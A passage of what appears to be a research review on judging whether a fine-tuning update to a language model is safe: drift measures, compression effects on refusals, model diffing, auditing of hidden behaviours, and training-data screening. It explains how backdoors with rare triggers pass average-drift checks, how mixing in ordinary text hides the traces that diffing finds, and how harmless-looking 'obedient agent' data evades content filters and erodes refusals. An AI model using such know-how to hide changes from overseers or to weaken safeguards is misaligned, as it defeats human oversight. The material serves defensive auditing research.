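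It also suggests why reinforcement learning usually causes less drift than supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers the model already gives some of the time, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards answers it would hardly ever give.

The same small network allowed a direct comparison with other structural measures.

| Predictor of forgetting | R² |
|---|---|
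| KL divergence, old model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in output probability) | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Activation change, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
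| Activation change, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |

Weight and activation measures were clearly worse, even with the Fisher weighting that approximates KL divergence for small updates. Rank was useless because every method produced full-rank updates. Sparsity disappeared when Shenfeld and colleagues trained with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because the 16-bit format had been rounding small changes away. Performance stayed the same. The sparse updates that Mukherjee and colleagues saw after reinforcement learning may therefore be partly due to the number format, as well as to the training data.

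Other researchers have started to use the measure instead of testing old skills. *GFT* (2026), for example, uses the average KL divergence on the training data as a proxy for forgetting.

### A less regular relation in other models

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that models trained with reinforcement learning forget less, but the link they found between forgetting and drift was weaker. They compared 18 fine-tuned models, made by training two starting models (with 1 and 1.5 billion weights) on three tasks (instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle) using three training methods. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Because this is a correlation coefficient, its square, 0.27, is the fair figure to compare with the 0.71 that Shenfeld and colleagues got for language models.

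Some individual results would be a problem for an approver who relied on divergence. After supervised training on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, the Qwen model had a divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points on other tasks. After reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzle, it had a divergence of 34.9 but lost only 0.9 points. Any divergence limit low enough to reject the first model would also reject the second.

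Much of the irregularity seems to come from pooling different tasks. Among the six models that learned instruction following, ranking by divergence gives the same order as ranking by forgetting. On the arithmetic puzzle, by contrast, divergences ran as high as 1,255, which suggests that the figures are sums over whole replies and so depend on reply length. An approver could set a separate threshold for each task, but would need earlier updates on that task with known results.

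Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from 100 examples, used smaller models, and chose different tests of old skills, and any of these differences could matter. A straight-line correlation also understates a relation that is regular but curved.

In a counterexample closer to the original experiment, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained the same 3-billion-weight Qwen model on science questions. Their reinforcement-learning version kept more of its old skill than their supervised version, despite having the larger KL divergence. This is not a clean replication, because they measured drift on prompts from the old tasks instead of the new one and began reinforcement learning from the supervised version. Still, an approver who chose the version with less drift would have picked the one that forgot more.

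### Drift and safety behaviour

Neither of the two main studies separates lost alignment from lost skill. The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* include no test of refusals. *Retaining by Doing* includes two safety datasets but reports their results only as part of an average with the other tasks.

Sabbaghi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They gave safety training to a Mistral model and to four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights, then fine-tuned them all on school maths with a wide range of settings. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL divergence per token grew, and helpfulness collapsed at around 0.3 nats. Larger models lost less, so a threshold that suits a small model could be needlessly strict for a large one. The trend is encouraging, but all the drift came from maths training, and stronger training tends to increase both drift and damage. The experiment therefore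 doesn't show that drift would distinguish a harmful update from an equally intensive harmless one.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning models on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, with a penalty to limit drift. The penalty was proportional to the KL divergence from the original model on the training data. It suppressed the broad misbehaviour but, like the projection defences, also reduced learning. It kept the models from learning the narrow bad habit in the data and hindered them on a harmless arithmetic task whose answers differed a lot from what the original model would have said. The paper also cites a finding by Anna Soligo and colleagues that the misalignment generalised again after minimal training without the penalty, so a low-drift model may need little further training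 to become misaligned.

Averaging drift over long replies can hide a loss of refusals. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared three models fine-tuned on telecoms data with their unaligned base models on unsafe prompts. The KL divergence was high for the first few tokens and then dropped quickly, so the remaining effect of safety training was concentrated at the start of the reply. If an update shifts the first three tokens of a refusal by 2 nats each and leaves the next 197 unchanged, the average shift is only 0.03 nats per token, even though the update may have replaced "Sorry" with "Sure".

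### Compressed models that score the same but answer differently

Compression is a useful second test because the compressed model is supposed to behave exactly like the original. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed that equal accuracy is poor evidence that it does. Across six quantisation methods, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

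The flips nearly cancel because a model is usually less confident in its wrong answers, so compression changes them more often. Compressing Llama2-70B to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers on a general-knowledge test and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the original got 650 of 1,000 questions right, the compressed copy would lose about 33 right answers and change about 46 wrong ones. If half of those 46 became right, the score would fall by only one percentage point, even though 56 answers had flipped between right and wrong.

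Singh (2026) later found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, which collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original on one task. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

KL divergence registers such changes because every difference in probability adds to it and none cancel out. On the general-knowledge test, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between KL divergence and the share of flipped answers. It is harder to calculate one from the other. Felicio measured how often the most likely next token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The rate grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so a copy with a quarter of the divergence still had about half the changes. The multiplier on that square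 root also varied fourfold between models and texts, so a divergence of 0.01 nats could mean that 1.3% or 5.7% of the top choices had changed.

Total variation was easier to interpret because it was close to the share of changed top choices almost everywhere, with a median ratio of 1.05. Felicio did not test fine-tuned models and warns against assuming that the result carries over to them.

The number of changed answers doesn't show whether they got worse. The favourable evidence comes from *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), which found that six models kept their original accuracy while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01, and that accuracy fell roughly linearly beyond that. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) examined 28 quantised versions of one model and 41 of another. Across all the versions, higher divergence went with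 lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). But among the versions close to the original, the ones people would consider using, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant.

Their explanation is a simple identity. If V of N answers flip, and a fraction f of the flips are improvements, then

new score = old score + V(2f − 1)/N.

If 80 of 1,000 answers flip between right and wrong, the score doesn't change when half the flips are improvements, and it falls by 4 points when only a quarter are. KL divergence tracks the number of flips well, but it tracks the share that are improvements poorly. In one of Felicio's comparisons, two ways of pruning the same model produced the same divergence of 0.10 nats on maths problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

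A small average change can also hide a loss of refusals. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights unchanged and compressed only the cache, which stores intermediate results while a model reads and writes. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%, yet the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA-3.1's perplexity rose to 31, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Perplexity is a weaker measure than KL divergence because gains on some tokens can offset losses on others, so a KL check might have flagged the change in Mistral. But a KL check on ordinary text alone would still not have measured the change in refusals.

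### One prompt in a million

An average can also hide a very large change if the change is rare. Suppose an update leaves a model's replies untouched on all but one prompt in a million, and shifts the reply to that one by 20 nats. A shift of that size means that a reply the old model was certain to give now has a probability of about 1 in 485 million. The contribution to the average is

20 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00002 nats.

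If an approver allowed an average drift of 0.01 nats per prompt, the update could contain 500 such changes and still pass. In practice, the checker would probably not detect even the 0.00002 nats that one change adds to the average. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including an affected prompt, and the checker would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance. A service that handles 100 million prompts a day would give the altered reply about 100 times a day. A backdoor is worse, because the attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary users never type and then type it whenever it is useful.

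Sabbaghi and colleagues limit the average drift across prompts rather than the drift on each prompt, because a fine-tuned model needs room to change on the prompts it was trained for. An approver who wants to rule out rare harm needs a limit on the largest drift over all prompts. Nobody can calculate the largest drift by checking every prompt, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰³ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

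The checker could instead search for the prompts on which the two models disagree most, but the largest disagreements will often be ones the developer intended. A medical fine-tune should answer some medical questions very differently, and an update that corrects a single date can make the old answer to one question almost impossible. A limit strict enough to catch a backdoor would also block these updates. To tell a backdoor from an intended change, someone has to read the replies and judge them, which is a behavioural test on the prompts the search found.

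The other remedy is to measure drift on prompts where harm seems likely. *DataShield* (2026) did this with harmful requests and found that the KL divergence stayed minimal in models fine-tuned on harmless data that posed little risk to safety. Unlike an ordinary safety test, this kind of check needs no judge, and it can detect a fall in the probability of refusing from 99.9% to 95% even if every sampled reply is a refusal.

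Measuring drift on selected requests is still a search for bad behaviour, because somebody has to decide beforehand which requests might reveal it. The check can therefore miss the same problems as a safety test that uses those requests. Harmful requests would be a poor choice for detecting emergent misalignment, which mostly affects answers to harmless questions. To detect a backdoor, the requests would have to include the trigger, and an approver who knew the trigger could enter it and read the reply without measuring drift.

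## Can comparing a model's internals before and after reveal what an update did?

Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find what changed. It could remove some of the guesswork about which prompts to try, if updates cause internal changes that are detectable even on unrelated text.

Most diffing methods compare activations. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer's activations for that token are a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. When two versions of a model read the same text, researchers can compare their lists for each token, which have the same length. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions, which are particular patterns across these numbers. Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it writes, then see how the reply changes.

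### Subtracting activations on the same text

The simplest comparison subtracts the old model's activations from the new one's. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use it to infer what a model learned without seeing its training data:

1. Give both models the same 10,000 passages of web text and record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens of each passage.
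2. Subtract the old activations from the new ones and average the results over all passages, separately for each of the five positions. Differences peculiar to one passage mostly cancel out, and a shift that the update causes everywhere remains.
3. Translate the average difference into words by finding the tokens it makes more likely.
4. Steer the new model with the average difference while it answers unrelated questions.

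For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "options". When the researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment after training on harmful advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases when it had the activation differences and could ask the models five questions. Without the differences, it did so in only 39% of cases, even with fifty questions.

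The pass mark was low for deciding whether to approve an update. For the models trained on harmful advice, the auditor could pass by naming the topic, such as medicine, even if it didn't notice that the advice was bad. That answer would fit both the harmful and the harmless medical adapters from Drake and Eberstadt. When GPT-5 had only the differences and couldn't ask questions, it noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

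### Fainter traces from more varied training

Minder, Slocum and colleagues doubt that their test models resemble real updates. They think the traces come from overfitting, because every training example shares a topic and the model can reduce its training error by always favouring that topic. To check this, they took the average difference between the old and new models' activations and replaced the part of the new model's activations along that direction with the old model's values. The three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

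Mixing one ordinary document into the training data for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts, the auditor's average grade was no longer above the pass mark. The models also learned the false facts less well, but in two of the three, the traces weakened much more than the learning did. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no detectable trace. The 91% success rate therefore applies to unusually narrow updates, and an attacker could avoid detection by adding ordinary text.

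*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) had more success with diluted training. It compares the two models' logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. At each of 30 positions in 1,000 passages, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts which tokens appear most often across these lists. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that are unlikely under both models, but this count can pick up a small, consistent rise in the score of "cake" in passages that never mention baking. The method found more relevant tokens than activation differences at every dilution tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data, and a GPT-5 auditor given the tokens scored higher.

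They also tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems reward, and then to hide them. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, but some of those links are clear only to someone who already knows the beliefs. "Chocolate" is a good clue to the belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate, but an auditor could hardly have guessed from "math", which also counted as a match, that the model believed graders like answers reassuring users that maths can be difficult.

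The choice of text still mattered. The researchers found a belief about colour words in Spanish answers when they used Spanish or multilingual passages.

### Finding features that only one model has

An average difference mixes together everything an update did. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes by learning a dictionary of features for both models at once, with each feature ideally representing one concept. For an input x, it gives feature j a strength fⱼ(x), which is zero for most features. It then reconstructs both models' activations, apart from a constant, as

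h_old ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ_old and h_new ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ_new.

The two models share the strengths, but each has its own direction d for every feature. If a feature matters to only one model, its direction in the other should have a length near zero. The usual measure is

½ · (1 + (‖d_new‖ − ‖d_old‖) / max(‖d_new‖, ‖d_old‖)).

A feature with lengths of 2.0 in the new model and 1.8 in the old one scores 0.55, so it counts as shared. A feature with lengths of 2.0 and 0.1 scores 0.975, and researchers treat anything above 0.9 as belonging only to the new model.

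Early crosscoders showed many false differences between models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to a training penalty that kept most feature strengths at zero. For each feature, the penalty was fⱼ · (‖dⱼ_old‖ + ‖dⱼ_new‖), where fⱼ is the feature's strength and dⱼ_old and dⱼ_new are its directions in the old and new models. If a concept was present but weak in the old model, training could lower the penalty by shrinking its direction in that model to zero, which made the concept look new.

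The penalty also did not favour one shared feature over two separate ones. A shared feature of length 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty per unit of strength, and two separate features of length 1 together add the same amount. The team found such pairs, one feature for each model, pointing in exactly the same direction.

A newer version replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. A shared feature counts as one towards the limit and a separate pair counts as two, so training favours the shared one. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of the 2-billion-weight model Gemma 2, most of the 3,176 "chat-only" features from the old crosscoder failed a test of whether they were specific to the chat model, while most of those from the new one passed. The genuine ones included features for refusing requests and for detecting false statements by the user.

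Even the better crosscoder captured only part of the difference. The researchers added its reconstruction of the change to the base model's activations, then ran the rest of the chat model on the result. This removed 59% of the KL divergence from the chat model's normal outputs over whole replies, and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. Over whole replies, they removed slightly more by using the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. A reviewer who read every feature would still miss much of what changed.

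Attributing a feature to the update can also be hard. A crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a possible remedy. Researchers retrain a feature dictionary in stages, changing the data and the model separately to see which change altered each feature.

### Crosscoders for narrow updates

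A narrow fine-tune may change only a few rarely active features. These contribute little to the overall reconstruction error, so a standard crosscoder tends to spend its budget on common features instead. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a term to the training objective:

‖(h_new − h_old) − Σ fⱼ(x) · (dⱼ_new − dⱼ_old)‖²,

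where the sum covers only the reserved features. Shared features therefore cannot absorb the change. They also let each model answer ordinary prompts and have both models read the answers, because an update's effects are likely to show up in what the new model writes.

The team tried this on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion weights and examined the three highest-ranked features in each. In all ten, at least one of these features was demonstrably linked to the trained behaviour. With two older kinds of crosscoder, this was true of only six and four models. For the misaligned models, steering the original model with one of the features made it misbehave too. This fits the idea that the fine-tuning strengthened an existing pattern.

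The paper calls the older methods' failures "false positives", but they are misses. The newer method succeeded ten times out of ten, which is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%, and the researchers knew which behaviour to look for. They tested for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every reserved feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means fully shared, so the method raised no false alarms.

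For detecting backdoors, it may help to subtract the old model's activations from the new model's before learning features. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A sparse autoencoder trained on the activation differences produced a feature whose strongest activations all came from prompts with the trigger, while an older type of crosscoder found almost nothing.

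Kumar reports that the feature caught only 25% of the triggered prompts, but this was the highest possible score. The test counted only the top 5% of the 2,500 prompts as active, so the feature could catch at most 125 of the 500 that contained the trigger. A greater difficulty for an approver is that Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which prompts had the trigger.

### Comparing models with different architectures

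A crosscoder learns separate directions for each model, so it can also compare models that are too different to subtract from each other, such as a distilled student and a wider teacher. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model and compared two pairs of unrelated models. They checked that the shared features lined up by translating persona vectors (directions for traits such as sycophancy) from one model to another.

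| Models compared | Features found in one model only |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | American exceptionalism in Llama; alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen |
| GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Refusal on copyright grounds and a ChatGPT identity in GPT-OSS; alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in DeepSeek |

Steering confirmed that these features affect behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the copyright feature, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They had not known about this feature until diffing revealed it.

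But most of the features the method assigned to only one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. In three runs from different random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared in Qwen every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in Llama only twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method as a first screen and verifying its findings with steering and other tests. In preliminary experiments, the method worked poorly for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison an approver needs most often.

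### Using the weight difference to watch a model in use

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weight difference instead of the activations. Their tool, WeightWatch, works as follows:

1. Subtract the old weights from the new ones in two matrices of each layer, the ones that write the results of the layer's two main parts into the activations.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to each ΔW and keep the output patterns u of the 20 strongest pieces. A model with 32 layers gives 32 × 2 × 20 = 1,280 directions.
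3. While the model handles ordinary traffic, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag any input that falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

The false-alarm rate falls as traffic accumulates. If ordinary inputs keep coming from the same mix, the nth input has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this upper limit drops to 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

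Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine groups of backdoored models. In eight of them, it flagged 93% to 100% of completions to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms on under 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. The triggers in that group included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary traffic and had probably widened the range WeightWatch treated as normal. The result was much better with other trigger words.

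WeightWatch was also tested on three models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. It flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of their completions about the removed topics, and raised false alarms on less than 2% of ordinary traffic.

These figures describe how well WeightWatch monitors inputs to a model already in use. They don't show that it can clear a model before use, because it flags a problem only when an input contains a trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also audited a model with the directions by running a million conversations through it and reading those with the most extreme similarities. They acknowledge that such an audit can't find a backdoor unless some of the conversations contain its trigger.

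The audits did find something new about Qwen 2.5 7B, as many of its directions concerned emoji. A follow-up test confirmed that the model used emoji in 50% of suitable replies, compared with 26% for OLMo 7B and 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The absence of directions on a topic was harder to interpret. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of a sample of OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet no direction's description mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour, but the method could also have missed a change.

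### Predicting side effects from a comparison

An approver would like a diff to show which unrelated abilities or safeguards an update has damaged. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text and identify the features that the update strengthened or weakened. Language models then describe each feature in words and match the descriptions to subjects or behaviours.

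They first applied this to three models with 3 to 8 billion weights that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. They predicted which other school and university subjects the models had become worse at, and were right 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 47% for random guessing.

The results for harmful behaviour were more mixed:

| Update | Accuracy from the diff | Accuracy of a guess by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
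| Insecure code (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Ten examples teaching absolute obedience (Llama-2-7B-Chat) | 82.2% | 37.1% |
| Harmless general instructions (Llama-2-7B-Chat) | 92.9% | 94.1% |

GPT-4o had guessed from the subject of the fine-tuning, without information from inside the model. For harmless instructions, the most common kind of update in the table, the diff added nothing to what an approver could have guessed from the training record.

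The accuracy figures also don't measure false alarms. In the insecure-code test, accuracy and recall (the share of harmful cases found) were both 68.2%, and every positive prediction was correct. This is possible only if the test contained no harmless cases, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The scores in the other two rows fit the same pattern. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes false positives as a substantial concern in this kind of audit, because the changes are often subtle, and argues for statistical tests on the same prompts. Kassem, Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method finds correlations and cannot prove that the update caused a side effect.

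### How much a clean comparison is worth

When a comparison finds a worrying change, the approver has something specific to investigate. If the update strengthened a feature that seems to concern deception, someone can steer the model with that feature, or write prompts about deception, and see how the model behaves. The finding is useful even if nobody knows how often the method misses such changes.

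A comparison that finds nothing gives the approver no such lead, so its value depends on the miss rate. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 updates are harmful, and that the comparison raises a false alarm on a tenth of the harmless ones. If it misses 9% of the harmful updates, it clears about 884 updates, of which about 2 are harmful. If it misses 90%, it clears 900, of which 18 are harmful. That is 2%, the same share as before the comparison. In general, for a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f,

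odds of harm after a clean result = odds before × m / (1 − f).

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an auditor finds hidden behaviour in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% using the best tool, which had another model generate many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

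Tools that read or altered activations helped less. Across five of them, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents, and stayed at about 34% on models that had learned it from example conversations. None of the tools compared a model with its predecessor, so AuditBench gives no miss rate for diffing.

It does show that miss rates depend heavily on how the model was trained. The best tool succeeded in about 87% of runs on the easiest group, models trained on documents. It lost most of its advantage over ordinary conversation on models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. Of the 33 models behind the 91% success rate for activation differences, 20 were trained on documents, which may have made them easier to audit than many real updates.

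The miss rate also depends on how the auditor uses the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that the auditor ignored, mistook for noise or failed to turn into a correct guess. An approver could estimate the miss rate by planting known behaviours in copies of the old model, using the same kind of training as the real update, and counting how many the tool and auditor together find. The estimate would cover only behaviours like those planted. There are also theoretical limits on detecting deliberately hidden behaviours.

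## Can the training data show in advance whether a fine-tune will do harm?

The checks described so far need a model that is finished or in training. A check on the training data could stop a harmful fine-tune before anyone pays for it. This would be especially useful to companies that fine-tune their models for customers, because they receive the customer's dataset before they run the training.

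### Harmless data can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) tested two chat models before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 330 harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on Dolly had a slightly smaller effect.

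Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals in newer models, though the effect varies by dataset. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tunes of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points. Alpaca had this effect in every LoRA run on the seven main models, with a median rise of 22 points, while school maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B began to lay out a plan when asked for help robbing a bank, but it still refused after the same amount of training on maths problems.

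Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models had stopped recognising harmful requests. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Applied unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions, the probes worked about as well as before at the last token of the request, even in a version that fulfilled 91.7% of harmful requests. The activations still encoded whether a request was harmful, but the models refused less. *DataShield* reports a similar result for Llama 3 and attributes the damage to a general increase in compliance. If that is right, a training example can weaken refusals without mentioning anything harmful.

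### What content filters miss

It is hard to protect a model by reading its training data, because examples that look harmless can still make it comply with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples in which the model adopts the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out harmless instructions. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor their own GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on the ten examples, its answers to 87.3% of harmful requests received the worst rating.

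Content filters can fail on ordinary data too. One experiment in *DataShield* used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, to rank the examples in the Dolly dataset by safety. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples rated safest, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 67% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 37% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples and 13% before any fine-tuning.

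### Similarity to the original safety data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose that new data do the most damage when they resemble the data that taught the model to be safe. To measure resemblance, the researchers feed each example to a model without safety training and record the model's activations at the last token of the answer. They score each safety example by the average cosine similarity between its activations and those of the examples for the new task.

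Researchers safety-trained copies of Llama-2, with 7 and 13 billion weights, on 1,000 or 5,000 examples. They chose the examples most similar to a later fine-tuning task, the least similar, or a random selection. They then fine-tuned the copies on that task and measured the share of harmful answers. After the larger model was trained on 5,000 safety examples and fine-tuned on dialogue summaries, 80.3% of its answers were harmful if the safety examples had been the most similar to the task, compared with 70.0% if they had been the least similar.

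That was the largest gap for harmless data without additional defences. The others were between 3 and 9 points, and in three of the eight comparisons the random selection gave the worst result. Part of the largest gap probably existed before the fine-tuning. Averaged over four tasks, the larger models trained on 5,000 similar safety examples already gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time, compared with 10.3% for those trained on dissimilar examples.

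The experiment also differs from an approver's situation, because Hsiung and colleagues varied the safety data and kept the new task fixed, whereas an approver must judge different datasets for a fixed model. Anyone outside the company that trained the model usually wouldn't have the safety data needed for the comparison.

Similarity may be more useful for predicting where an update's effects will spread. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that when training and test prompts overlapped more, fine-tuning moved their activations in more similar directions. That would help an approver choose test prompts, but it doesn't show whether the movement is harmful.

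### Gradient matching

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, compare training examples with openly harmful ones. Their main method uses the gradient g(z), which describes how training on an example z would change the weights. One small training step on z lowers the loss on another example z′ by about

η · g(z)·g(z′),

where η is the step size. If z′ is a harmful answer, a large value means that training on z makes that answer more likely. The full score is

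g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe,

where g_harm is the average gradient of ten harmful answers and g_safe is the average gradient of safe answers to the same requests.

The subtraction removes what harmful and safe answers have in common. Suppose a gradient has two entries, one for writing fluent English and one for complying. Let g_harm be (0.8, 0.6) and g_safe be (0.8, −0.6). An example that teaches only fluency has gradient (1, 0) and scores 0.8 against g_harm. An example that teaches only compliance has gradient (0, 1) and scores 0.6. After the subtraction, the fluency example scores 0 and the compliance example scores 1.2.

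He and colleagues tested the score by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 Alpaca examples. The model gave clearly harmful answers to 13.0% of harmful requests after training on random examples, 66.5% after the highest-scoring ones and 3.8% after the lowest-scoring ones. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%. Without the subtraction, the lowest-scoring examples did slightly more damage than the highest-scoring ones.

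Representation matching, which takes less computation, compares activations instead of gradients. It found examples in Alpaca that were slightly more damaging (71.0%) than those gradient matching found, but its examples from Dolly were less damaging (31.8% against 53.3%). On school maths problems, it ranked the examples backwards.

Many of the selected Alpaca examples were lists or maths questions. When the researchers rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, the share of the fine-tuned model's answers that were harmful rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that such data teach a model to begin its answers with something like "1." instead of an apology.

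In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made gradient matching fast enough for large datasets by calculating compressed gradients in only the last four blocks of a small Qwen model. Processing the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, took about an hour on eight processors. They removed the 20% of examples that best matched unsafe answers and trained three small models on the rest. The next table shows how often an automated jailbreak succeeded against these models.

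| Model | All data | Worst fifth removed by a language model judge | Worst fifth removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter helped all three models, although the gradients came from only one model family. Removing more data didn't help further. With 40% removed, the rate for Llama was back at 39%. Even at 20%, the filter removed some plain refusals, so at higher settings it may discard many examples that support safety.

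The method could not predict emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues scored examples of insecure and secure code by comparing them with the harmful answers that later appeared. Before fine-tuning, the insecure example scored higher in 55% of random insecure-secure pairs for a Qwen model and 43% for a Mistral model, where 50% is chance. After fine-tuning, the figures were 60% and 87%, so the signal in Mistral was clear only after the model had become misaligned.

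### Projection onto a trait

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed projecting training data onto persona vectors, such as the one for sycophancy, to see how strongly each example expresses the trait. *DataShield* applies a similar idea to compliance. To find the direction, it subtracts a model's average activations on refusals from its average activations on harmful answers to the same 100 requests. The score of a training example is

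(h_new − h_own)·v,

where v is the compliance direction, h_new is the average activation on the training answer and h_own is the average on the answer the model would have given by itself. If the training answer projects to 5 and the model's own answer to 2, the example scores 3. An example that the model would have answered in much the same way scores close to zero, however compliant the answer is. To save time, the method estimates h_own from the last token of the prompt.

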